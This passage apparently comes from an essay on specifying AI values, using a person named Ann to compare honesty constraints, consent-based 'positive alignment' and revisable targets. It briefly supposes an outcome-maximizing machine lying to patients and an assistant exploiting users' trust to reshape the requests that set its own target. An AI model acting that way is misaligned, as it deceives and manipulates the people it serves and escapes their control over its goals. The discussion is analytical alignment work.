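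Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit because a machine that only maximized good outcomes would find some lies useful. For example, exaggerating a treatment's benefits could make a patient more likely to stick to it. A machine that maximizes θ* may have the same reason to lie, unless θ* gives honesty enough weight. In Ann's case, the minimum would permit practice, friends and the band without choosing between them, but it would stop the machine from telling her that her reflection had produced a single answer when it hadn't.

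Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively support human flourishing while leaving people to decide what flourishing means for them. They distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that somebody else defines or enforces. Ann might ask an assistant to remind her to practice because she wants to live up to her own higher-order goals. The assistant wouldn't need to know where a thousand years of reflection would lead. The order in which she encounters arguments could still affect her request. For example, she might ask for reminders only because she had just read an article about achievement. But she could cancel the reminders after talking to her friends, whereas a θ* with a fixed base time would stay the same.

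*The Specification Trap* (April 2026 version) treats this lack of revision as the central danger. It argues that a target becomes unsafe when it stops responding to the process it governs, and recommends systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people. The paper accepts that nobody yet knows whether this can work, and one of its examples shows why it might not. An assistant builds trust with its users, who then "consent" to things they would never have approved without that relationship. If Ann can revise the assistant's target, the assistant may be able to alter that target by changing what she asks for.
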